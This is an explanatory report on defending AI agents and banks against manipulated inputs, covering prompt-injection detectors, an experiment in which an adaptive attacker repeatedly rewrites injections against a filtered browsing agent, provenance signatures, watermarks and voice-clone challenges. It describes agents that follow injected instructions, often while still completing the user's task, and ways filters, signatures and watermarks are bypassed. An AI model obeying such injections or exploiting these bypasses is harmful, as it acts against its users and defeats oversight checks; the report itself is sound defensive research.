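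They then trained a small detector on the screenshots. Besides the usual penalty for a wrong classification, training adds a penalty for each pair:

penalty = log(1 + e^(0.5 − d))

where d is the attacked page's score minus its clean copy's score. If the two scores differ by only 0.2, the penalty is 0.85. If they differ by 4, it is 0.03. A plain layout or an unusual topic raises or lowers both scores together, so the detector can reduce this penalty only by responding to the injection.

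The table compares the result with those of four general-purpose models that the researchers prompted to do the same job. The shares of attacks caught are calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rates.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean screenshots flagged | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on page pairs | 93% | 6.1% | 93.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28.1% | 78.7 |
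| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 33.8% | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 6.7% | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 12.5% | 34.5 |

The general models are all small or cheap, and larger models might do better. On text versions of the same pages, GPT-6 Astra had an F1 of about 91 but flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower F1 of 84 to 87 but flagged only 4% to 5%. The trained detector also had an advantage because it had been trained on other pages from the same collection.

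Its 93% is not comparable to the 12% to 29% for imperceptible attacks, because nearly all the injections in BrowseSafe++ are explicit written instructions, and every one appears in the page's text as well as in the screenshot. The collection also started with pages that Perplexity's own classifier or a list of telltale phrases had flagged, so it lacks attacks that neither caught.

### Thirty screens in one task

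An agent may look at 30 screenshots while it books a trip. With a false positive rate of 6.1% per screenshot, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is 1 − 0.939³⁰, or about 85%, if the errors are independent. If they cluster so completely that a task gets false alarms on every screenshot or on none, only about 6% of tasks are affected.

Real screens fall between these extremes because consecutive ones tend to come from the same site, with the same menus, colours and layout. A detector that misjudges one page of a site will probably misjudge the next. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked a general vision model whether each of a set of phone app screens was authentic and unmodified. The model flagged 35 of 96 clean screens (36.5%), including 70% of the Spotify screens but none of the Amazon ones. A shopping task within Amazon might never trigger a false alarm, while a task in Spotify would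 almost certainly trigger one within a few screens.

An operator can therefore infer little about any particular user from the average. The Amazon result was not a success either, because the model caught only 44% of the attacks there, compared with 58.7% across all apps.

### Harmless text that stops a task

Nobody seems to have published a count of the tasks that a screenshot or voice filter would stop by mistake. The nearest measurement is for text filters. Many developers use small prompt-injection detectors to screen the tool outputs that agents read, such as calendar entries and payment confirmations. Zhuowen Liu tested 15 of these detectors in October 2026 for *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026).

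Liu took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated office and banking environment, and replayed the correct sequence of tool calls with no attack and no language model, so all 339 tool outputs were harmless. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of them. If a single flag stops a task, the detector would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message that said only that the password had been updated.

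These results can also be used to check the independence formula. With an average of 3.5 outputs per task, the formula gives the predictions in the third column.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped if errors were independent | Tasks actually stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 70% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
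| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula is nearly right for ProtectAI v2 but about 20 points too high for Prompt Guard 1, whose errors were concentrated in fewer tasks. So two detectors with almost the same false positive rate can cause quite different amounts of disruption.

Ordinary test data would not have revealed the problem, since ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. Tool outputs are records full of field names and punctuation, and this format seems to trigger false positives in some detectors. Removing the field names cut PIGuard's false positive rate on a related set of outputs from 20.0% to 6.7%.

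A filter's detection rate on one benchmark was also a poor guide to its rate on another. With false alarms held to 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs, trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, caught 82.2% in AgentDojo and 100% in a second agent benchmark. Having an attack's wording in the training data did not by itself help. In the second agent benchmark, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections whose wording was in its training data and 55.8% of the others.

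A bank choosing a signal filter can copy Liu's method by running the filter on recordings of its own genuine calls and counting how many customers the filter would have interrupted. The test needs only genuine calls, which are plentiful. Liu found that detectors ranked in roughly the same order by false alarms on both agent benchmarks, so this measurement may be more reliable than a detection rate.

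The 69% figure does not carry over to voice or face filters. ProtectAI v2 made errors because of the format of text records, which has no direct equivalent in sound, although compressed calls cause a similar problem for speech detectors. Errors may cluster more on a phone call than in a task, because the customer's voice, handset and connection stay the same throughout. The result also does not prove that filters must interrupt most tasks, since some text detectors flagged almost nothing harmless.

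Some developers use the detector only to decide which inputs get a more resource-intensive check. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that each false alarm then leads to one extra check. It studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and found a shortcut much like the silences in speech datasets. Simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position of a message, separated attacked moments from clean ones with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

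### A filter with a working agent behind it

Chen and colleagues ran one of the few experiments in which a filter protects an agent as it carries out tasks. The agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, worked through 1,024 tasks in a sandbox. A text version of their detector checked each page first and substituted a notice for any page it flagged. The attacker was a program that started with a real injection and used the agent's response to rewrite it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts.

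| Outcome | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed, no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |
| Original injection succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |

The filter blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but the agent already resisted most of those injections without it. The filter mainly delayed attackers who kept trying. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded against the protected agent, 848 used a page that the filter had passed.

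Delaying an attacker can still be useful. In the experiment, the attacker could reset the sandbox after every failure and study what the agent had done, but a stranger attacking a real customer's agent would usually see much less. If the operator notices repeated attempts and stops them after eight, the filter prevents nearly a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

The filter flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the agent completed a similar amount, 6.6 percentage points, fewer of legitimate users' tasks. The drop could be considerably larger for an agent that had to read many pages for each task.

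Chen and colleagues tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page when asked only to classify it. Recognising an attack and refusing to act on it are evidently different abilities. This is a good reason to run the detector as a separate step, even for a capable agent, and let ordinary software enforce the result.

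Users may not notice when a filter fails. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, such as a file or a message, the protected agent also completed the task its user had set.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments includes a full gate, which could let an agent read a flagged page but require confirmation before any payment based on it. The filters only block or classify the input. A full gate would probably allow many of the tasks that the browser filter prevented, and it might also stop attacks that the filter missed. Nobody has measured either effect with a voice or screenshot filter.

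The experiments also include few real users. *Piggybacking on Perception* recruited 20 volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory, but only to test whether people notice the hidden instructions. It remains unknown how many customers would give up after a false alarm or approve a confirmation without reading it. A bank needs those numbers to work out what each check costs and when it is worthwhile.

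The experiments also count attacks without measuring how much harm each could do. In the audio benchmark, changing a phone setting counts as much as authorising bank transfers. Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring harm, because they separate attacks that change something from attacks that only alter the agent's answer. With the filter in place, 67% of the first kind and 91% of the second succeeded within 64 attempts.

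No experiment in this section tests speaker verification, a synthetic-speech filter and a face check together in front of an agent that can make payments. Multiplying their separate error rates would be a poor substitute, because the checks may not fail independently. A customer calling from a dark street on a weak connection might fail both the voice and face checks, and a thief who has prepared a good voice clone may well have prepared a good face swap.

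A bank could run the missing experiment, but it would have to supply the attacks itself. At 17 fakes per 10,000 calls, it would need about 59,000 calls to get 100 fakes from real attackers, and it might never learn about the ones that succeeded. Testers could instead call with cloned voices of consenting volunteers and try to take money from dummy accounts, while the bank randomly chose which genuine customers went through the filter. This would show how much money the filter saves and how many customers it drives away.

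## Checking where a signal came from

The filters described so far look for signs of manipulation in the content itself. An operator can also check where the content came from, or compare it with something the attacker does not control, such as the customer's phone.

### The case against letting a detector decide

The survey *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) argues that a detector's result should not be decisive when an agent controls physical equipment. Detectors fall behind new generators, as the benchmark results confirm, and physical systems leave less room for delay and error than banking does. A protective relay, which disconnects a faulty power line, may work on a cycle of 4 milliseconds, far too short for deepfake detection. A false alarm can also do harm if it makes an operator or controller intervene in a grid that was working normally.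 The survey therefore recommends checking where data came from and whether it is consistent with the physical world, and keeping detectors as one layer among several.

Detecting a synthetic voice also doesn't show who is driving it, which a bank needs to know when a customer legitimately speaks through one. In *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, Gerstner (2026) tried to identify the driver with a speaker verification model. The unmodified model grouped clips by how the voice sounded, so it needed retraining to respond to the driver's manner of speaking.

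Most incoming media, including ordinary phone calls and most photos, carries no proof of its origin. A bank that refused everything without proof would lose nearly all its customers, but if it accepted unproven media, a thief could send a fake without proof. The bank therefore still needs a way to judge the signal itself. The survey's design also depends on this, because it asks for confirmation on a second channel only after a detector's score crosses a threshold, so a fake that the detector misses never prompts a request for confirmation.

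This objection is much weaker where one organisation owns the sensors. A grid company can require every meter to send proof of origin and reject data that lacks it, but a bank cannot do that with its customers' phones.

### Matching data to the mains frequency

The survey's case study is a power grid. In *ANCHOR-Grid*, Hatami, Qu and colleagues (2025) try to protect digital twins, which are software replicas of equipment such as substations. Operators use these twins to monitor the grid, so an attacker who feeds a twin false readings could make an overloaded substation look normal.

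The defence uses the mains frequency as a reference. In the United States this is nominally 60 Hz, but it wanders by about 0.02 Hz in either direction as supply and demand change. The fluctuations are nearly the same everywhere on an interconnected grid and hard to predict. The system works as follows:

1. A sensor records the mains frequency once a second, typically for ten seconds.
2. Software smooths these values and hashes them, which means converting them into a short code that changes if the input changes. It combines this code with a hash of the equipment's readings to make a signature.
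3. The sensor sends the readings, the frequency values and the signature in an encrypted packet.
4. The server compares the frequency values with its own record for the same period. If the correlation is below 0.8, it rejects the packet.
5. The server recalculates the signature from the message and rejects the packet if the two differ.

The correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together:

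ρ = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the two sets of values, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Suppose the server recorded 60.01, 59.99, 60.02, 59.99 and 59.97 Hz. A sensor that sends 60.01, 59.98, 60.02, 59.99 and 59.97 has a correlation of 0.98 and passes. If a forger guesses 59.99, 60.01, 60.00, 59.98 and 60.02, every guess is within 0.05 Hz of the server's value, but the correlation is −0.49 because the guesses mostly rise when the server's values fall and fall when they rise.

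The researchers tested the system with forged packets and simulated network faults:

| Test | Forgeries detected | Genuine packets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 forged packet per 500 genuine | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 forged packet per 50 genuine | 97.5% | 1.5% |
| 5% of packets lost | 90% | 3% |
| Highly irregular delays | 88% | 4% |

Detection was 96.5% with 5% noise added to the frequency values and 88% with 20% noise. The system caught 94% of replayed signatures that were five seconds old and 98.5% of those that were two minutes old. The more recent ones were probably harder to catch because mains frequency drifts slowly.

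With one forged packet per 500 genuine ones in the first test, only about half the flags would be right. In the second test, with one per 50, about 56% would be right. The paper reports precisions of 99.8% and 98.4%, but those figures fit a test with equal numbers of forged and genuine packets.

The survey describes the case as a real-world deployment, but the results come from a virtual grid. The researchers also built a small device that reads the frequency from a mains supply. The simulated attacker had the system's keys but did not know the current frequency values. This assumption favours the defence, since anyone can measure those values from a socket on the same grid. The paper acknowledges that outsiders have access to the signal and relies on device identifiers as extra protection. An attacker with the keys, an identifier and access to a socket could presumably still produce packets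 that pass the check.

Validation takes seconds, which is fast enough for monitoring a digital twin but too slow for protective relays. The researchers also did not deploy a language-model agent, so the case shows how an operator might check data before an agent uses it, but not how an agent would behave. A later design, *RESILAGENT* (2026), places language-model agents beside a grid's digital twin. Several agents look for anomalies in different kinds of data, another combines their findings, and the response includes a human checkpoint. The twin provides a baseline of normal operation to compare with the incoming data.

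*A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) explains that mains frequency can also get into ordinary recordings through the hum of appliances or the flicker of lights. A bank could in principle use the hum to tell whether a caller's voice is live or an old recording. But a customer calling from a park may have no hum in the background, and a customer on holiday may be on a different grid. A thief using a voice cloner in London could add the correct hum from the nearest socket. A matching hum is evidence of when and roughly where someone made a recording, but not of whose voice it is.

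### Signed media records

The best-known standard for proof of origin comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera, editing program or image generator writes a record, called a manifest, of how it made or changed a file. It ties the manifest to the file with a hash and signs the manifest with a private key. A validator recalculates the hash and checks the signature against the signer's certificate.

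A valid record should show who signed the statements and that nobody has since changed them or the protected parts of the file. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that such a record does not show that the statements are true. Even when they are true, the scene may be faked. If a thief prints a false bill and photographs it with a signing camera, the record will correctly state that the picture came from a camera.

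Records are also easy to lose. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), signing is optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the record. An attacker can also remove one deliberately, a threat that *Origin Lens* (2026) includes in its security analysis of an image-checking app. The bank can therefore infer very little from a missing record, because an honest customer's photo usually arrives without one too.

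A fake image can carry a valid provenance record. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe validator still showed the signature as valid. Another validator showed it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional because an online check could compromise privacy.

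The researchers also replaced the timestamp on a signed image and changed the location in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro without validators detecting either change. One genuine image from Arizona's state government passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. Some of their suggestions went into version 2.3 of the standard, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

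Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition, is more optimistic but sets conditions. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence proof, because its owner may be able to tamper with it. They want cameras to sign content inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware. They also stress that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

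This makes the builder's signature on a bill more useful to the bank than the camera's signature on the customer's photo of it. The photo can at best prove that the camera photographed a piece of paper with an account number on it. If the builder sends a signed PDF, and the bank already has a reliable way to identify the builder's key, the signature is evidence that the builder issued that account number. The bank would still have to trust the builder to protect the key.

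### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the sound or pixels, so it can survive copying that strips a signed record. Some watermarks carry a number that a validator can use to find the lost record, and Young and colleagues favour combining the two in this way. Finding a watermark is evidence that a particular program made or processed the content, but not finding one proves little, because an attacker can use a generator that doesn't add watermarks.

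*A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares watermarks with ordinary deepfake speech detectors on the same recordings. The researchers embedded one 16-bit message in real speech and the opposite message in fakes, then measured how well a watermark detector could tell the two apart after the audio was altered. The table gives equal error rates on ASVspoof 2019 for two watermarking systems, Timbre and AudioSeal, and for AASIST with pretrained speech features.

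| Change to the sound | Speech detector | Timbre | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 0% | 0% |
| Background noise | 1.73% | 1.31% | 2.91% |
| Room echo | 4.41% | 0% | 57.08% |
| Opus, a codec for internet calls | 27.55% | 17.35% | 47.38% |
| DAC, a neural codec | 0.27% | 0.01% | 97.40% |
| WavTokenizer, a neural codec | 15.92% | 50.12% | 60.95% |
| Pitch shift | 48.36% | 52.62% | 47.30% |
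| Average of all 17 changes | 12.41% | 8.87% | 24.29% |

Timbre did best on average, but it performed no better than chance against WavTokenizer and pitch shifting. The Opus test was harsh because it included bitrates far below those of a normal internet call. Every system failed under pitch shifting, but a thief trying to pass speaker verification might not be able to use it, because a large shift would also make the clone sound less like the customer.

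This comparison favours watermarks because every clip carried one. On a real call to the bank, neither the customer's natural voice nor a clone made by a program that doesn't add watermarks would contain one. The results show how well watermarks survive, so Timbre's 8.87% is not an estimate of how many fraudulent callers it would miss.

AudioSeal's 97.40% on DAC means the codec reversed the evidence, so fakes almost always seemed more genuine than real speech. Young and colleagues warn of deliberate versions, which they call reversal attacks. If a bank automatically blocked anything with an AI watermark, an attacker could lock a customer out by adding one to the customer's real photos. If a signed record and a watermark contradict each other, the gate should treat the origin as unknown.

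### Asking the caller to whisper

A live call has no file to sign, but a bank can give the caller a task that a voice cloner handles badly. In *PITCH* (2024), Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues tested 20 such tasks, including whispering, singing and speaking over music. They collected 18,600 recordings from 100 people and used the voice-conversion program FreeVC to make 1.6 million fakes from them.

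Their system gives each response a degradation score:

M = [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)] / 3

C is 1 if the caller performed the task and 0 otherwise, W measures the words lost, and R is the sound quality out of 5. Suppose the task is to whisper a sentence. A real caller who whispers, loses 10% of the words and has a sound quality of 4 scores 0.10. A cloner that turns the whisper into ordinary speech, loses half the words and has a sound quality of 3 scores 0.63. The researchers flagged any score above 0.25.

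This score had an AUC of only 0.56 on normal speech but averaged 0.887 across the ten best challenges. The AUC was 0.97 for cupping a hand over the mouth and 0.92 for whispering. It was only 0.51 for clapping, partly because the cloner turned claps into noises that the software accepted as claps. Holding the nose failed because human judges thought that only 43% of the real recordings complied.

Challenges took about six seconds each, and most participants said they were willing to do them. On a harder set with equal numbers of real and fake clips, the software was right 87.7% of the time and people 72.6%. Showing people the software's answer raised their accuracy to 79.4%. Replacing their answer with the software's when the software was more confident raised accuracy to 84.5%, still lower than the software alone.

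If the software's error rate were the same for both groups, the bank would wrongly flag about 59 of the 483 genuine customers who want to pay someone new, and miss about two of the 17 thieves. That is too many errors for the software to make the final decision, but the bank could send flagged callers to another check. The bank would also need an alternative for people with speech impediments, whom the researchers leave to future work.

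The score does not include the speaker's identity, so a thief could pass the test by turning off the voice cloner for six seconds and whispering in their own voice. To prevent this, the bank would also have to run speaker verification on the whisper, but whispering removes much of what makes a voice recognisable.

Challenges also go out of date. Six of nine tasks from an earlier study were ineffective against FreeVC. Mittal and colleagues did not test commercial cloners such as ElevenLabs. They argue that some challenge will always work because cloners do not simulate the physics of the human voice. But a cloner may be able to pass without simulating it if its developers can train it on enough recordings of people whispering and cupping their mouths.

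### Confirmation on a second channel

Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, recommends a second-channel check, such as confirmation in a bank's app, for any sensitive request that arrives by voice or video. An attacker then has to control both channels. The bank must choose the second channel itself, for example by calling the number it already has on file, because an attacker would supply a number they control.

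Attackers can still trick the customer into helping. Xavier mentions real-time phishing, in which the attacker persuades the customer to reveal a one-time code, and "MFA fatigue", in which repeated requests wear the customer down until they approve one. Showing the payee and the amount helps, but not if someone has already convinced the customer that the payment is legitimate.

In their survey, Hatami and colleagues rate second-channel checks as needing little computation but adding a lot of friction, so they reserve them for the most powerful commands. Running the checks only when a detector flags an input reduces the friction, but attacks the detector misses then skip the check, unless the bank also requires confirmation for certain actions regardless of the detector's score.

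### What an attacker would need

The delays for signed records, watermarks and second-channel confirmation in this table are rough estimates, because the studies did not measure them.

| Check | What the attacker must control | Delay | User effort | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains frequency | The sender's keys and a socket on the same grid | About 10 seconds | None | Can reveal location |
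| Signed record | A trusted signer's key or device | Very short | Little | Can reveal device, time and place |
| Watermark | A generator that adds none, or a way to damage or forge the mark | Very short | None | May carry a tracking number |
| Spoken challenge | A cloner that can perform the task live | About 6 seconds | A short, odd task | More recorded speech, but no enrolled voice |
| Second channel | The customer's device, or the customer's judgement | Seconds to minutes | One approval | A phone number or device on file |

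For the £4,000 phone payment, the second channel is the best of these. To get past it, the thief would need something other than a better voice cloner, and it works even when the call carries no proof of origin. A spoken challenge is a reasonable fallback for customers who cannot use the app, as long as passing it does not by itself authorise the payment.

For a video identity check, a signed record would supplement the tests of the camera and data path only if the phone's hardware protected the signing key.

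None of these checks is much help to an agent that reads web pages, because even a signature on a genuine forum page does not show who wrote each post.

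## What deployed systems show

Most figures on deepfakes in real calls and identity checks come from companies that sell detectors. They have access to traffic that banks rarely share with outsiders, but they also benefit when the threat looks large. Even an honest vendor cannot count the fakes its product missed. The bank usually learns of those only when a customer reports stolen money, and by then it may be impossible to tell whether the voice was synthetic.

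A vendor's clients may not be typical, since a bank that has just suffered a wave of fraud has more reason to buy a detector. Each vendor also decides what to count. Pindrop, a US company that screens calls for banks and insurers, said in late 2025 that 1 in 106 calls showed "signs of deepfake activity", according to TechIntelPro's *Pindrop, BT partner to secure UK enterprise call centers*. It has also reported AI-generated elements in more than half of fraud attempts on healthcare contact centres, according to Biometric Update's *Zoom expands Pindrop deepfake detection to customer service*. The first figure is a share of all calls and the second is a share of fraud attempts, and neither "signs" nor "elements" has an agreed meaning.

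In *AI Insight Forum*, Pindrop's chief executive, Balasubramaniyan (2023), told US senators that the company had analysed more than 5 billion calls and detected over 3 million fraud events of all kinds, or roughly 0.06% of calls. Pindrop's later rate for deepfakes alone is about 16 times as high. Fraud may have grown a lot in two years, but the two rates also count different things, and many of the calls with "signs of deepfake activity" may not have been fraud.

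Pindrop also says, based on internal data, that AI-driven fraud rose by more than 1,200% in 2025. Without the starting number, readers can't tell whether that means a few dozen extra cases or many thousands. Pindrop attributes the rise to synthetic voices becoming fast enough for live conversation, replying within about 1.2 seconds. That explanation is plausible for 2026, but four of the fast systems it counts arrived in December 2025, too late to explain much of that year's rise.

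Accuracy claims are no easier to use. Balasubramaniyan put Pindrop's accuracy at over 99%, and at 90% for fakes from unfamiliar synthesisers. If 0.17% of calls are fake, a program that passes every call is 99.83% accurate without detecting any fakes. The company now makes a more informative claim, that Pindrop Protect detects 80% of fraud with under 0.5% false positives, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop now available on FICO Marketplace, makes Time’s influencer list*. But this covers all fraud, including by thieves who use their own voices, and a detection rate measured on live calls can include only the fraud that somebody eventually discovered.

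Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, found "no way to compare efficacy among vendors" of deepfake detection in its report on face biometrics, as quoted in Biometric Update's *The agentic caller always rings at scale*. It tells buyers to ask instead for evidence of tests against presentation and injection attacks. Gartner's finding is a little too pessimistic for speech, because several vendors have published results on the same public benchmarks, though none of those benchmarks contains a particular bank's calls.

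### Seventeen calls in 10,000

The rate of fake calls in the bank example comes from Reality Defender, another company that sells detection. In a late 2024 webinar, it said that 0.17% of the 10,000 calls a day handled for one large bank, or 17 a day, were deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake detection advancing with multi-signal approach*. It is unclear how long the company counted, or whether an investigator confirmed that the 17 calls were fake or the system only flagged them.

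If the 17 fakes a day are raw flags, the true number could be well below or above 17. A filter that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 genuine calls would produce about 10 false alarms a day, so only about 7 of the 17 would be fake. A filter that raises no false alarms but misses half the fakes would also flag 17 when the true number was 34.

The count would have other problems even if every flag were correct. A thief who calls ten times adds ten to the count, and ten harmless calls from customers' automated assistants might do the same. Thieves may have favoured the bank as a target, or avoided it because it had a detector. Voice cloning has also improved since 2024.

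Pindrop's rate of 1 in 106 is about 0.94%, more than five times Reality Defender's. That difference could change what a bank should do. At the higher rate, a caller who passes the stronger filter from the earlier example has about a 0.05% chance of being fake, so the bank should confirm every $50,000 payment regardless of the filter's result.

### What the police count

The best official figures for 2025 come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million. This was the first IC3 annual report with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

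Little of that money went to people imitating a customer's voice. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, and the AI in them may be a chatbot or a fake celebrity video. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million. The FBI has no category for deceiving a bank's voice check. The nearest category is probably identity theft, with 460 AI-related complaints and $1.6 million in losses.

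Reality Defender's figure of 17 deepfake calls a day at one bank amounts to about 6,200 a year, more than a quarter of the total number of AI-related complaints the FBI received. Both numbers could be right, because the vendor counts attempts, most of which may fail, while the FBI counts complaints, mostly from people who were deceived. A bank that blocks a fake call has little reason to file a complaint. The FBI also warns that many victims don't realise AI was involved, although some may blame AI wrongly.

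Hong Kong shows a similar gap. In June 2024 a legislator cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in a year. The government's written reply, *LCQ9*, listed three deepfake fraud cases since police began keeping separate statistics in 2023. Police do not keep such statistics for every crime. Asked in July 2026 how many blackmail cases involved deepfakes, the government replied in *LCQ11* that police had received 2,143 blackmail cases since January 2025 but kept no breakdown by use of AI, because AI is a tool and not a category of crime.

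### Two gangs that got past identity checks

In the first of Hong Kong's three cases, a deepfake deceived an automated check. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a gang used identity cards stolen from at least eight people to open 54 bank accounts and make up to 90 loan applications. When a lender asked for facial recognition, the gang used a face-swapping program, according to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program*. Four applications succeeded, for a total of HK$200,000 (about US$26,000).

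The gang used AI-generated images in only 20 of the loan applications, according to The Star's *HK cops encounter fraud syndicate that used AI-generated images* (2023). Between one and four of those 20 succeeded, including one for HK$70,000. The face check failed in the successful applications, but it may not have worked in the others either, because lenders might have refused those for ordinary credit reasons. The government's account mentions no deepfake filter, so it is unclear whether a filter missed the face swap or the lenders didn't have one.

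A second gang, active from September 2024 to April 2025, altered the identity document instead. It used AI to add new facial features to the photos on lost identity cards, then submitted the altered images with selfies to open bank accounts, according to The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22*. The online identity checks accepted the pairs. If the selfies were genuine pictures of gang members, liveness detection and a deepfake filter on the selfie would have correctly passed them, and only a check on the document or the issuer's records could have exposed the forgery. Police have not said whether the banks screened the card images for manipulation.

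A bank that compares a caller's face with one stored at enrolment is better protected against this second method, because the thief cannot supply both pictures. Neither deceived system was an agent that could move money by itself, though an open account or an approved loan is valuable enough to attract thieves.

The Arup fraud, in which an employee transferred about HK$200 million after a video call, involved no automated check. Police believe the fraudsters made the video beforehand from public footage of the impersonated officer. There was no real interaction in the meeting; the fraudsters gave their instructions, ended the call on a pretext and continued by text message. The employee's judgement failed, as did whatever approval the company required for large transfers. A live question or a call to a known number would probably have exposed the fraud. A signal filter on the video call might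 also have exposed it, but the police account does not mention one.

Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, has since asked banks to use several defences at once. In August 2025, its *E-Banking Security ABCD* (2025) added deepfake detection to a list of measures that begins with in-app authentication. In the accompanying *Good Practices for Countering Deepfake Attacks* (2025), the HKMA tells banks to vary liveness tasks at random and to prevent video injection by having their apps take pictures directly from the phone's camera. Its *Remote on-boarding of individual customers* (2026) replaced older rules on opening accounts remotely in September 2026.

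### Synthetic callers who are not thieves

Until recently, a security company that detected an AI voice on a call could decline the request. *The rise of AI agents is jamming up security firms* (Semafor, 2026) reports that this no longer works, because people have begun to use personal agents for jobs such as paying tuition fees and gathering health information. A bank that rejected every synthetic voice would also block some of its customers' agents.

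A better detector would not solve this, because legitimate callers may also use synthetic speech. Suppose 100 customers a day have an AI agent phone the bank, alongside the 17 thieves with cloned voices. A perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag all 117 calls, but only 15% of them would be fraud.

In 2023 Balasubramaniyan described call security as checking whether the caller is a real human and whether it is the right human. A customer's AI agent fails both tests but may still have permission to pay a bill. In March 2026 he told Semafor that access had become "a spectrum of decisions", because an agent may act for a person, an institution or nobody.

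Reality Defender sees the same difficulty but is less welcoming of AI callers. Its executive Gabe Regan argues that an AI caller with a billing dispute uses up the contact centre's capacity "without generating a legitimate human service interaction". That is true only in the sense that the caller isn't human, since the bank has to deal with a real dispute whoever makes the call. Regan also cites a Gartner forecast that AI will resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help by 2029, and concludes that many of those contacts will come from AI callers. The forecast could equally come true if the callers are human and the company uses AI agents to answer them.

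Customers who speak through a synthesiser because of illness present an older version of the problem. If the device uses a clone of the customer's own earlier voice, no analysis of the sound alone can distinguish the call from one made with a thief's clone. The bank could record in advance that a customer uses such a device, but it should not then switch off the filter without replacing it, because a thief who learned of the arrangement could use any voice cloner freely. The bank should instead direct that customer's calls to the app or to a code typed on the keypad.

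For the £4,000 payment, the filter's label has to be combined with who is behind the voice and what they may do. In these invented cases, the bank has already established both:

| Caller | Synthetic voice | Acts for the customer | May order this payment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer, using a speech device | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pay |
| The customer's AI agent, limited to £200 | Yes | Yes | No | Ask the customer to approve |
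| A thief's clone of the customer | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| A relative without authority, in their own voice | No | No | No | Refuse |

The filter gives the first three callers the same label, but each needs a different response. Establishing permission is the hard part. In comments to NIST on the identity of AI agents, Pindrop argues that valid credentials at the start of a session are not enough. The bank also needs to know that the customer delegated the task and that any later approval is authentic. Even then, an agent with a valid identity and valid delegation could make a wrong payment because it exceeded its instructions or had read a prompt injection on a web page before it phoned.

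### What vendors offer in 2026

Products for websites are more advanced, because software can identify itself to a site with a signature. In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (2026), Zohaib Ahmed, head of the detection company Resemble AI, divides web agents into declared, undeclared and disguised. Declared agents name themselves, sometimes with a cryptographic signature. Undeclared agents leave traces of browser automation. Disguised agents imitate ordinary visitors, and Ahmed considers them nearly impossible to detect by browser fingerprint. He looks instead at click timing, typing and groups of sessions that pursue the same goal.

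Fingerprint, which sells visitor identification, claims to detect authorised agents with "100% certainty", according to Help Net Security's *Fingerprint enables enterprises to tell trusted AI agents apart from bots* (2026). Its scheme includes agents from OpenAI, Manus and others. Near-certainty is believable for agents that prove their identity, but the claim doesn't cover agents that disguise themselves. Identifying a visitor as a Manus agent also doesn't show who sent it, since a thief can use Manus too.

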